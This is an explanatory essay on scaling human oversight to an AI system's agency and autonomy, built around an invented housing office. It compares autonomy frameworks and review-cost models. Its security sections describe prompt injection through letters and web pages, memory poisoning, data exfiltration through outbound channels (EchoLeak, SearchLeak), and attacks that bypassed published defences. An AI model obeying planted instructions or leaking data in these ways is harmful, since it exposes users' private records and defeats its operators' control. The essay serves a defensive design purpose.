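# Matching oversight to autonomy: AI tools that only read and summarise, and AI systems that act on their own

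## What separates a tool that reads from a system that acts

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to check what it produces and to correct or stop what it does. A *summarisation tool* is an AI system that condenses documents, messages or meetings for a person to read. A *fully autonomous system* starts and completes actions itself, while people at most monitor it and can step in. Some systems fall between the two, such as those that draft letters or wait for permission before they spend money. It seems reasonable to watch a summarisation tool less closely than a system that can pay invoices, but only if the tool is as limited as it looks and nobody relies on its summaries for a serious decision.

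*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how companies were using AI by mid-2026. Staff used it internally for coding, research and scheduling, where a person or a test could check the result. With customers, firms kept it to narrow, high-volume jobs such as turning submitted documents into structured data. The researchers were not yet sure whether flexible, highly autonomous systems had a workable use in dealings with outsiders.

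### Four versions of one tool

An invented housing office illustrates the differences. It lets homes to tenants and receives 1,000 letters a day, in which tenants report leaks, dispute rent charges, ask to add a partner to a tenancy or give notice to leave. Caseworkers answer the letters and keep the tenancy database, the official record of who lives where and on what terms. The office can choose among four versions of an AI tool, all running on the same language model.

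A caseworker using the *summariser* opens a scanned letter, clicks a button and gets a few lines on what the tenant wants. The summariser can look up the tenant's file but cannot change it, and the summary appears only on that caseworker's screen. The *drafter* does the same and adds a proposed reply, which the caseworker edits, copies into the mail system and sends. Both tools are *read-only*, meaning they can retrieve information but cannot change records, send messages or trigger actions.

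The *approved sender* is connected to the mail system. A caseworker gives it the morning's letters, and it drafts replies and holds each one until the caseworker agrees to it. This hold is an *approval step*, a point where the system must wait for a person to permit a specific action. The *unattended agent* starts whenever the scanner delivers a letter. It sends the reply and changes the tenancy record without anyone's approval. Staff can read its log and switch it off.

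Suppose a tenant writes that she may have to give up her flat in June if her employer cuts her hours, and the model treats this as notice to leave. The summariser gives a caseworker a false summary. The caseworker will catch the error if she reads the letter, but she may not read it because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The drafter also gives her a letter accepting the notice, which she must still send herself. The approved sender sends that letter if she carelessly clicks to approve it. The unattended agent writes to the tenant and enters a June end date, and the office may offer the flat to somebody else.

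How bad the last case is depends on *reversibility*, meaning how easily and completely someone can undo an action. A caseworker can correct the date in a minute, but it is much harder to take the flat back from a family who have already given up their old home.

### How a language model becomes an agent

All four versions contain the same model, so the difference must lie in what surrounds it. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes a large language model as a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment from the ones before. On its own, the model only produces text. According to *Phronix* (2026), it keeps nothing between calls except what the caller puts back into its prompt.

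**Tools** let a model's text trigger actions in other software. A program called a harness sends the model the letter, some standing instructions and a description of the available functions, such as "search tenancy database" or "send letter". If the model's output contains a request for one of these functions, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The next output may be a request for another search or the finished reply. Reid and colleagues describe this cycle as planning, acting and observing, and treat it as what distinguishes an agent from a system that runs a single prompt or a fixed workflow. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using software tools.

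**Permissions** determine which requests succeed. The harness executes a tool call only within the limits that the user has granted, so the office can let one copy of the model read the tenancy database and another copy write to it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) makes the same point about deployments in general, noting that a system's reach can change from one setting to another without any change to the model. The corresponding rule in computer security, *least privilege*, is to give a system only the access its present task needs, so a summariser would not get access to a mail account.

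**Memory** carries information from one run to the next. *Memorix* (2026) uses the term for all the state that survives across turns and sessions, including rule files the software loads at the start and fragments it finds by searching an outside store. A note from March that a tenant needs large print can thus affect a reply in June, even if the note is false. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Amazon Web Services, November 2025) lists memory poisoning among the new risks. In this attack, someone plants false information that corrupts later decisions, possibly for other users too.

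**Triggers** determine who or what starts a run. A caseworker's click starts the summariser, while the arrival of a scan starts the unattended agent. Reviewers can easily overlook a change from the first to the second because it adds no tools or permissions, but it removes the person who used to look at each letter first.

Each of these additions gives more scope for *prompt injection*, which is text that someone places in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. A tenant could add a line in pale grey type telling the system to confirm that all rent arrears are cleared. The summariser might then produce a misleading summary, while the unattended agent might change the account. An attacker can also use injected text to get information out, which requires an *outbound channel*, any route by which information can leave a system. The mail connection is an obvious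 example, but links and images in a system's answers also count, so even the summariser may have an outbound channel.

A buyer cannot tell from the word "agent" which of these parts a product has. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the term has no standard definition and compare two companies' versions. OpenAI's version, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", stresses the absence of the user. Anthropic's depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, issued with five partner agencies, describes agents as taking actions without human intervention. Read strictly, that would exclude the approved sender, though it plans its work and uses tools much as the unattended agent does.

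### Agency and autonomy

Agency and autonomy describe a system better than the label does. *Agency* is what a system can reach and change: its data, tools and permissions. *Autonomy* is how far it proceeds without a person starting, directing or approving its steps. The two are separate properties, although they rise together in the four versions of the housing tool.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. Its agency is low because it can do very little, but its autonomy is high if it runs all day in the background of an application, working through large numbers of sums without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has high agency but low autonomy.

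Safin and Balta's example is closer to office work. Their monitor continuously scans new legislation, writes structured briefings and posts them to an internal dashboard, while a supervisor reads the output and watches for exceptions. Nobody starts or approves a briefing, but Safin and Balta still class the monitor as read-only because it cannot alter any system of record. That seems right as long as only people read the dashboard. If another program acted on the briefings, there would be a good case for treating posting as a kind of writing.

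The housing office could also raise autonomy and agency separately, with two small changes. Setting the summariser to process all 1,000 letters overnight would raise its autonomy but not its agency. Giving the caseworker a button that made the tool end a tenancy would sharply raise its agency, while she remained in charge of every step. Safin and Balta call this second kind of system a "supertool", meaning that it is powerful, often irreversible in its effects, and wholly dependent on a human operator.

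Agency and autonomy can vary separately, but Safin and Balta argue that they are coupled, so a designer cannot choose them independently. The more a system does alone, the fewer chances a person has to correct it, so it will work reliably only if its agency stays within what the model can handle without help. They also treat reversibility as part of agency, which an approval step does not change. A caseworker's approval makes a wrong letter less likely, but no easier to recall once sent. Singapore's media and digital regulator, IMDA, likewise counts the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy as distinct risk factors.

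Some sources use these terms differently. Reid and colleagues call the reach of an agent's tools and permissions its "action space", and use "agency" only for the capacity to act purposefully. AWS uses "agency" for both what a system may do and how freely it may work out its own method, though the second fits more naturally under autonomy.

### Four scales

Long before language models existed, human-factors researchers divided automation into stages based on how much a machine does for people. Four recent scales apply this idea to AI agents.

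Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington rank only autonomy, using the role left to the user. At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for single tasks. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning with the agent and can take over its work at any point. At level 3, the agent leads and the user is a consultant who supplies preferences and advice. At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs consent for something consequential. At level 5, the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off switch. The "user" in this scheme may be another AI agent, so a level 4 system could in principle get its approvals without any person involved.

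Safin and Balta, who work at a Bavarian state research institute, use those five levels as one axis of a grid and add five levels of agency as the other. At agency level 1, a model works only on the text it receives. At level 2, it has safe local tools, such as a check for missing fields in a form. Level 3 adds read-only access to outside sources. At level 4, the system can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records. At level 5, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and updates to authoritative records.

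AWS describes four "scopes" of AI system, using the example of booking a meeting. In scope 1, "no agency", a person asks the system for free times and then books the meeting by hand. In scope 2, "prescribed agency", the system offers to send the invitation and waits for approval. In scope 3, "supervised agency", the system books the best slot as soon as a person makes the request. In scope 4, "full agency", the system finds in a meeting summary that six people agreed to a session on Friday and books one without being asked. AWS also provides a long table of security controls for the scopes.

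The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) also describes four levels. At level 1, "observe", the agent has read-only access to defined data sources, and only the person who made the request sees its output. At level 2, "advise", the agent still has read-only access, but it produces drafts and recommendations that people review and carry out themselves. At level 3, "act with approval", the agent needs explicit human consent for every action. At level 4, "act autonomously", the agent works within set limits while people look at exceptions, logs and overall results.

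The table shows where the four versions of the housing tool fall on each scale, with Safin and Balta's legislation monitor in the last row. The housing tool is invented, and its placements are based on the published definitions.

| | Feng and colleagues | Safin and Balta | AWS | Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the scale ranks | Autonomy, by the user's role | Autonomy and agency, separately | Agency and autonomy, together | Autonomy, with conditions on access |
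| Summariser | Level 1, operator | Autonomy 1, agency 3 | Scope 1 | Level 1, observe |
| Drafter | Level 2, collaborator | Autonomy 2, agency 3 | Scope 1 | Level 2, advise |
| Approved sender | Level 4, approver | Autonomy 4, agency 5 | Scope 2 | Level 3, act with approval |
| Unattended agent | Level 5, observer | Autonomy 5, agency 5 | Scope 4 | Level 4, act autonomously |
| Legislation monitor | Level 5, observer | Autonomy 5, agency 3 | No matching scope | No matching level |

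Two of the entries are debatable. The drafter belongs at level 2 if the caseworker and the tool pass a draft back and forth, but it is closer to level 1 if it produces one text on request and then stops. The approved sender's agency depends on who receives the letter. In one of Safin and Balta's cases, a public body's system emails incoming documents to the responsible department. They rate that system at agency level 4, partly because the department's staff can correct a mistake. The approved sender is rated 5 here because a tenant who receives a wrong letter about her home may simply act on it.

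### Where the scales disagree

The last row of the table shows the most serious difference. AWS defines agency and autonomy separately and notes that a system may have much of one and little of the other. But its comparison of the scopes raises both together, from none to limited to high to full. A read-only system that starts itself fits none of the scopes, because scope 1 requires a person to begin each run and scope 4 assumes comprehensive access. The supertool poses the opposite problem because scope 2 would include both a system that sends a reminder after approval and one that ends a tenancy after approval. Within a month, Huang (2025) proposed in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* that the AWS scheme have several dimensions.

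Gartner's ladder has much the same gap, though its author, the analyst Shiva Varma, sees the problem. *Many autonomous agents doomed by governance failures* (2026), an article from the trade publication CIO.com, quotes Varma as writing that organisations must assess autonomy and scope independently, and that the four levels cover only autonomy. Yet the two lower levels both require read-only access, so the ladder already includes a judgement about access. The legislation monitor fails the level 1 test for another reason too, since its briefings go to a dashboard and not to a single requester.

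The scales also treat drafting differently. AWS puts the summariser and the drafter in one scope because neither can change anything. Gartner separates them because of automation bias, in which a recommendation can anchor the reader's judgement even when the reader carries out the action. Gartner's distinction looks more useful for an office whose staff answer hundreds of letters under time pressure.

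The scales disagree even more about systems that need approval. A system that must get approval before it sends anything ranks near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, because it does nearly all the work before it contacts anyone. AWS's scale puts it at the second level, because nothing changes without consent. A "level 4" agent waits for permission in one scheme and acts alone in Gartner's, so a contract or policy that mentions a level number needs to name the scale.

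At the upper end, the frameworks differ on what people can still do. Feng and colleagues leave the level 5 user only an off switch. Safin and Balta allow the observer to intervene, and AWS considers it critical that people can correct the system's course. Only AWS classifies systems partly by what starts them. If a caseworker started the unattended agent by hand each morning, AWS would move it from scope 4 to scope 3, while Gartner would leave it at level 4.

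Commercial interest is a reason for some caution about the two ladders, because Amazon sells the cloud services on which customers build such systems and Gartner sells advice on how to govern them. Gartner's announcement opens with a forecast that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps, but it includes no supporting data. None of this makes the levels wrong, and a single ladder is easier to explain to a busy manager than a grid of 25 cells. The academic scales also lack testing. Safin and Balta describe their account of which combinations are workable as qualitative and in need of empirical study. The grid is still the better starting point for the housing office because it requires separate answers about what the tool can change and who is present when it does.

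## Why a system that only reads may need less oversight

The summariser cannot change anything, and a caseworker starts every run. The argument for checking such a tool less closely than the unattended agent has four premises. First, the tool's output has no effect until a person acts on it. Second, its errors spread no faster than people work. Third, it takes no actions that someone would have to undo. Fourth, the time spent checking it is needed more for riskier systems. All four are roughly true of the summariser, but each depends on how the office uses it.

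The caseworker can check a summary against other information. If it treats a tenant's worry about June as notice to leave, she can compare it with the letter, the file or a phone call she remembers, and nothing happens to the tenancy until she acts. Safin and Balta make a different argument about their legislation monitor. They consider the risk of a consequential wrong action minimal because the system can only read. Read-only access gives this protection even when readers are inattentive. A caseworker who believes every summary will still not delete the tenancy database or send letters ending every tenancy on a street, whereas an agent with the right permissions could do either. But read-only access helps with an ordinary mistake, such as a misread notice, only if somebody spots the error.

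Speed matters because a machine can repeat one mistake many times before anyone checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a planted instruction to ignore a rival's prices. The agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the same page would have placed one bad order. The summariser's errors likewise pass through caseworkers one letter at a time, but a systematic fault, such as treating every mention of moving as notice, would reach all the caseworkers on the same morning.

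Nobody has to undo a summary, since the caseworker can close it, but she may have to withdraw a letter she sent because of it.

If a proper check of one letter takes three minutes, checking all 1,000 would take 50 hours a day, the full working time of about seven caseworkers. Those hours might do more good if staff spent them on letters that end tenancies. This assumes that managers move the hours to riskier work rather than cut them.

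Darapaneni and colleagues combine several of these ideas in one formula, in which expected harm is the probability of failure × exposure × action authority × propagation. Exposure is the value at risk in the affected system. Action authority is what the system may change without a human, and propagation is the number of further steps before somebody catches the failure. An organisation can reduce authority and propagation without making the model more accurate. They present the formula as conceptual, and nobody should apply it literally. The summariser has zero action authority, so the formula gives an expected harm of zero, but a false summary can still lead a caseworker to end a tenancy.

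### How much depends on the catch rate

Suppose, for illustration, that the model gets 2% of the housing office's 1,000 daily letters wrong, or 20 a day. If the unattended agent handles the letters, all 20 errors take effect. If staff use the summariser and catch 80% of the errors, 4 take effect. If they catch only 20%, 16 do. In general, the number of errors that take effect is the number of letters × the error rate × (1 − the catch rate). Read-only access is not itself a factor in this formula, so the summariser does better than the agent only because staff can catch its errors. When they catch only 20%, the advantage shrinks to four errors a day.

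The errors also differ in severity. Suppose 15 of the 20 are minor, such as a repair request sent to the wrong team, and cost £10 each to fix. Another 4 are wrong answers about rent, which cost £100 each in corrections and distress. The last is the false notice to leave, which costs £5,000 because another family has moved in by the time anyone finds the mistake. In the table, staff are assumed to be equally likely to catch each kind of error.

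| Illustrative case | Errors that take effect each day | Expected daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser, staff catch 80% | 4 | £1,110 |
| Summariser, staff catch 20% | 16 | £4,440 |
| Unattended agent | 20 | £5,550 |

That assumption matters a great deal. If staff catch all the minor errors and one rent error, they have caught 80% of the errors but left £5,300 of harm. They would leave only £250 of harm by catching the false notice and three rent errors, although these make up 20% of the errors. An office that wants to justify light checking therefore needs to know which errors its staff catch as well as how many.

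The cost of an error also depends on whether someone finds it in time to reverse it. The false notice costs £5,000 only once the office has let the flat again. A tool that leaves the next step to a person gives people more time to find the error, unless that person takes the step immediately.

The share of errors that staff catch can depend on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. Caseworkers may therefore check summaries better when the summariser shows the letter beside the summary than when they have to open another program to see it.

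### When does review cost more than it saves?

Darapaneni and colleagues also offer a model of how much to review. An organisation chooses *a*, the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, between 0 and 1. Reviewing one action costs *c*. An unreviewed action causes expected harm *h*, which takes account of how likely an error is. The variable *β* sets how fast harm grows as more actions go unreviewed, since one unnoticed error can feed into the next action. The expected cost per action is then:

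*T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)*

As *a* rises, the organisation spends less on review but suffers more harm, and the harm grows at an increasing rate. The cheapest point is where the saving from skipping one more review equals the extra harm:

*a\* = (c − h) / (2βh)*

If this result lies between 0 and 1, it is the best share to leave unreviewed. If *h* is greater than *c*, the organisation should review everything. If *β* is zero and *h* is less than *c*, it should review nothing.

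In the book's three examples, *β* is 1.5. When harm is 80% of the cost of review, the best share to leave unreviewed is 8%. When harm exceeds the cost of review, it is zero. For a low-stakes agent whose harm is "a third of review cost", the book gives 78%, but that figure fits a ratio of 0.3, and a ratio of exactly one third gives 67%. The book also says full autonomy is not optimal even when harm is below the cost of review. However, its formula permits full autonomy once harm falls to *c* / (1 + 2*β*), which is a quarter of the cost of review in these examples. The model therefore supports very light oversight of low-stakes work more strongly than the surrounding text does.

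Applying the model to the housing office shows why an average can mislead. At £20 an hour, a three-minute check costs £1. The expected harm per unreviewed letter averages £5.55, which suggests that the office should review every letter. But suppose 800 of the letters are routine repair requests, which contain all 15 minor errors and nothing worse. Their expected harm is about 19p each, below the 25p needed to justify review if *β* is again 1.5. The other 200 letters carry an expected harm of £27 each. Reviewing only those 200 would take 10 hours a day instead of 50. The paper likewise recommends a separate level of autonomy for each class of action, and notes that the law may require review of some classes whatever it costs. However, someone has to sort the letters. If the same AI model does it, a notice to leave that it misfiles as a repair request won't be reviewed.

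The model's weakest assumption is that reviewers catch every error, so that reviewed actions do no harm. If they catch only a share *d*, the formula becomes *a\** = (*c* − *dh*) / (2*βh*). In the book's case where harm is 80% of the cost of review, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 8% if reviewers catch every error and 35% if they catch a fifth, because poor review prevents too little harm to justify its cost. The expected cost per action also rises by about half. An office whose staff approve everything would do better to make checking easier or reduce what the system can damage than to take this result as a reason to stop checking.

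The paper acknowledges that nobody has estimated the model's parameters in a real deployment. The office would also have to count tenants' losses, which never appear in its own accounts. For now, the formula is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter, and it cannot give a manager a specific review rate, such as 8%.

### What happens when machines move from information to action

How well people catch errors may depend on how much of the job they still do themselves. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four stages. In *information acquisition*, a machine gathers or filters data, as the housing tool does when it looks up a tenant's file. In *information analysis*, it combines the data into an assessment, as when the tool writes a summary. In *decision and action selection*, it recommends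 or chooses what to do, as when the tool drafts a reply. In *action implementation*, it carries out the chosen action, as when the tool sends the letter. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Most used students as participants. Because few of the experiments reported standard effect sizes, the team ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure from −1 to 1 of how consistently one ranking follows another.

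More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked (an average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when the machine broke down and people had to take over (−0.34 across nine experiments). People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29 across 11). This trade-off is called the lumberjack effect, because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

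Six of the experiments compared machines that only supported analysis with machines that also supported the choice of action. Among these, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same team ran both. Tau also measures only how consistently performance fell, not how far.

The result only partly supports the argument for read-only tools. The boundary in the meta-analysis is between analysing information and choosing an action, so it separates the summariser from the drafter, although both are read-only. A caseworker who reads a summary still has to decide what to do, while one who receives a finished reply may only have to agree. In the breakdown experiments, participants knew that the machine had stopped and had to do its work by hand, which is different from having to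 notice that a summary is false.

A later test had different results. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after failures did not appear. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and doubted that researchers could use data from simple systems to predict performance in complex ones.

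Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces. But they object that the simulated failure was in the plant's pressure relief system, while the software that helped the crews kept working and may well have helped them manage the fault. They add that the study did not measure routine performance and perhaps had too few crews to detect a difference. These are good objections, and Wickens and colleagues still regard the question as open for complex work. Answering letters is probably more like the laboratory tasks than running a reactor is, but experienced caseworkers differ from the students who did those tasks. The evidence gives the office a moderate reason to keep its staff choosing the action, and a weaker reason to assume that they will catch errors in summaries.

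### The case against one standard for everything

Gartner's *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026) argues against imposing the same controls on every AI system. Controls that suit an autonomous agent are too heavy for a simple tool, so they slow down delivery and encourage "shadow development", in which staff build or use tools without approval. An autonomous agent also needs stricter controls than those that suit a simple tool. For read-only tools whose output only the requester sees, Gartner recommends limited data access, user authentication, usage logs, and basic functional and security tests.

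The point about unsanctioned use is plausible. A caseworker who has to wait three months for an approved summariser may paste tenants' letters into a public chatbot, where the office has no log and no control over the data. The strict rule would then produce less oversight than a lenient one. Gartner gives no figures for how often this happens, but an office could measure it by comparing staff visits to public chatbots before and after it tightens its rules. Strict controls also don't require slow approval, since an office can approve a tool within a week and still require its staff to read every letter.

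Gartner's unsupported forecast that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 adds little to this argument. It is unclear what would count, since a company with 200 agents might qualify by demoting one, and a demotion may show that the company's governance works. Even if the forecast proves right, it will mainly support stronger controls on autonomous agents, and it would not show that companies can safely relax their checks on summarisation tools.

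### When a summary works like a decision

A critic could reply that a summary can determine what happens as surely as an action does. If the caseworker always does what the summary implies, she carries out the decision but has no effect on it. Her involvement may even make matters worse, because a letter with her name on it suggests that someone has considered the case.

This objection holds wherever people do not check. Suppose staff use the overnight summaries to choose which 100 of the 1,000 letters to open, and file the rest. If the 20 errors are spread evenly, 18 are in summaries of letters that nobody opens. Even if staff read the other 100 letters perfectly, they would catch only 10% of the errors. A tenant whose summary leaves out her broken heating gets no reply, even though no system has sent a letter or changed a record.

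Sometimes people cannot check a summary, however careful they are. A manager who missed a meeting and has only its summary cannot tell that the tool left out an objection. A caseworker who has the original letter but only twenty seconds to read it is in much the same position. Lighter oversight is reasonable where readers have the original, the time and knowledge to compare it with the summary, and a record of catching the errors that matter. If any of these is missing, the office should choose its checks according to the decision that follows from the summary, even though the tool can only read.

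## How to classify a system and check that it can only read

The argument for checking the summariser lightly assumes that it can only read. The office can test this before anyone uses the tool, but it needs an inventory of everything that surrounds the model. It should classify the system by what its permissions allow, whatever the supplier calls it.

### Making the inventory

The inventory begins with every tool the harness offers the model and every credential the system holds. A credential is a password, key or token that another system accepts as proof of who is asking. The summariser has one tool that opens scanned letters, another that looks up tenants' files, and an account for each. Unused tools that came with the product belong on the list too, since the model may call them anyway. Many suppliers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models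 to other software. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that a model can discover and call tools automatically, and that the set on offer may change over time.

Staff list what each credential can read and change, using the permission settings in the tenancy database. Suppose the look-up tool runs any database command the model writes, and the technician who installed it gave it a copy of a caseworker's account. That account can end tenancies, so the tool belongs at level 5 for agency on Safin and Balta's grid, even though the supplier sells it as read-only and it usually only reads. It stays at that level until the technician gives it an account with fewer permissions.

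What the tool can read also matters. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person can hold back the reply, but by then the agent has read the sensitive records and may disclose them by some other route, which can be impossible to undo. A read-only summariser is therefore safer if it can open only the file of the tenant who wrote the letter than if it can open every file.

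Staff then record what starts the system. Only a caseworker's click should start the summariser, so they look for schedules, mailbox rules and other programs that can also call it. They list who sees the output, including anyone who can read stored copies in a log. They also check what information the system carries over between uses. The summariser should carry nothing over from one letter to the next.

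The last entry is who or what uses the output next, which is easy to miss because it lies outside the tool. A colleague in another team can connect a new program to the summaries without changing the summariser or telling the person responsible for it.

OpenAI's guide has a useful term for summing up these answers, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential thing an agent can do before an independent person or system has to make another decision. If the summariser has the right account, this effect is a misleading summary on one caseworker's screen, or a leak if the tool has an outbound channel. If the summariser has the copied account, it could end somebody's tenancy.

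If the inventory confirms what the supplier promised, the summariser keeps its place at autonomy level 1 and agency level 3 on the grid.

### When the summary goes somewhere else

The same summariser needs a different classification if its output goes beyond the caseworker's screen. The table compares three illustrative arrangements. In the second, the tool saves each summary as a note in the tenant's file. In the third, a separate reply agent watches for new notes and acts on them.

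| | Screen only | Shared record | Shared record and reply agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system can change | Nothing | Notes in the tenant's file | Notes, letters to tenants, tenancy dates |
| What starts it | A caseworker's click | A caseworker's click | A click starts the summary, and the new note starts the reply |
| Who sees the output | That caseworker | All caseworkers | All caseworkers and the tenant |
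| What it remembers | Nothing | Earlier notes | Earlier notes |
| Who or what uses the output next | The caseworker, with the letter open | Any caseworker, perhaps without the letter | The reply agent |
| Maximum completed effect | A misleading summary | A false note on file | A tenancy that ends by mistake |

The summariser needs write permission to save its notes, so it is no longer read-only. On Safin and Balta's grid it moves to agency level 4 if staff treat the notes as provisional and can easily delete them, and to level 5 if the notes count as the official record. The tenant who feared she might have to leave in June now has a false note on file that she gave notice. A caseworker who picks up her case in May may never open the letter. The summariser will also find the note when it looks up her file for her next letter, and may treat its own mistake as background. The office could avoid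 giving the tool write permission by having caseworkers paste in the summaries themselves. A false note would still do as much damage, but a caseworker would have had the chance to reject it.

With the reply agent, the summariser may not have changed. A reviewer who looked at the two systems separately would find that one writes notes and the other works from the office's own files, and might think both were reasonable. Together they do what the unattended agent does, except that a person starts the process with a click and may not know that a letter will follow.

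The meeting scheduler that AWS places in its highest scope has this structure, because it books meetings from notes that another stage has summarised. That stage would be an ordinary summarisation tool if a person read its output, but when the scheduler reads it, a line in the summary works as an instruction. Suppose somebody says "we should probably talk about this next week", nobody replies, and the summary lists a meeting as agreed. Six people then receive an invitation to a meeting that none of them arranged. They can decline it in seconds, but this kind of error is much more serious for a tenant who receives a letter accepting notice she never gave.

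The office should therefore classify the chain as one system for oversight purposes, however the law treats such combinations. Staff can follow each summary forward until it reaches either a person who can check it against the letter or an effect outside the office's software. Everything along that path belongs in the same inventory, and the chain has at least as much agency as its most powerful part.

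### How a tool that changes nothing can leak data

Read-only permissions stop a system from altering records, but not from sending information out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains that a model receives its operator's instructions and the document it is reading as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. An attacker who controls part of the document may therefore be able to make the system look up private data and pass it on.

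Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as an outbound channel, because a web address can contain information. For example, a program that fetches an image sends the image's address, including any information in it, to whoever runs the server.

The housing summariser always has two of the three capabilities, because it reads tenants' files and letters that anybody can post to the office. It can therefore leak data if it also has the third, an outbound channel, which its database permissions wouldn't show. An answer window that loads images from the web is one such channel.

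Two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's emails and files, show that the danger is real. EchoLeak became public in June 2025 and let outsiders take data from the assistant remotely. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025) reports that Microsoft had rolled out a fix. The security company Varonis disclosed the second flaw, SearchLeak, in June 2026. It could have exposed emails, calendar details and indexed files. Microsoft rated it critical, though its numerical score was only 6.5, and has since mitigated it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

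Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, conclude that such assistants need least privilege and several layers of defence, including strict rules on what their output may load. Willison warns buyers that suppliers have usually fixed flaws like these quickly by closing the outbound channel in their own product, but cannot do the same for a customer who combines tools from several suppliers.

### The Rule of Two

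Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: (A) it processes untrustworthy inputs, (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it changes state or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously, but only with a person's approval or some other reliable check.

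Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. An attacker sends a spam message instructing the assistant to collect the private contents of the inbox and send them back. The developer can block this by removing any one property. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send a message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

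Willison (2025) points out in *New prompt injection papers* that his trifecta concerns only data theft, while the third property in Meta's rule also includes changing things. The housing office's unattended agent reads letters from strangers, has access to the tenancy database, and both sends mail and edits records. It has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it should not run unattended. The office cannot limit itself to letters from people it trusts, and an agent without tenancy data would be of little use. The office would therefore have to restrict what the agent can send and change, or add an approval step, which would turn the agent into the approved sender. The summariser complies with the rule as long as it has no outbound channel.

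A summariser that complies with the rule can still be inaccurate. Meta says the rule does not address an agent's ordinary mistakes, its excessive privileges, or less severe effects of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. Meta also accepts that a design can satisfy the rule and fail anyway, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

The rule also has a weakness when systems form a chain, because it counts properties within a single session. The summariser reads untrusted letters and private files. The reply agent has private files and can send mail, but reads only the office's own notes. Each seems to have two properties, but the notes are summaries of letters from strangers, and an instruction in a letter may survive the summary. The office would therefore need to treat every note as untrusted input, which gives the reply agent all three properties. Meta's own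 example of an internal coding agent supports this approach, since it filters data sources by author.

### Can the office rely on the model to resist?

Models are getting better at recognising planted instructions, but their record is still mixed, which gives the office more reason to worry about channels. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their methods to each. Willison reports that they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, and that human attackers defeated all of them.

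By August 2026 the best systems did far better. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a test that the AI company Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in the automatic mode of its coding tool. This is a strong result for coding agents, but it leaves two doubts for the housing office. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.4%. A real attacker can also keep revising a letter until one works. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and still preferred to keep harmful tools and data out of an agent's reach.

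He also thinks the outbound channel is usually the easiest of the three capabilities to remove. This is clearly true of the summariser, which needs letters and files to do its job but not the web.

### What enforces read-only status

The simplest approach, a standing instruction such as "never change a record", is not enough to make a tool read-only. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* explains that a language model's output is probabilistic and that planted text can override an instruction, so the model may respect a limit nearly every time but cannot reliably enforce it. AWS recommends fixed controls outside the model that determine which tools it can use, which operations it can perform and which data it can reach. An attacker who manipulates the model still cannot get past these controls.

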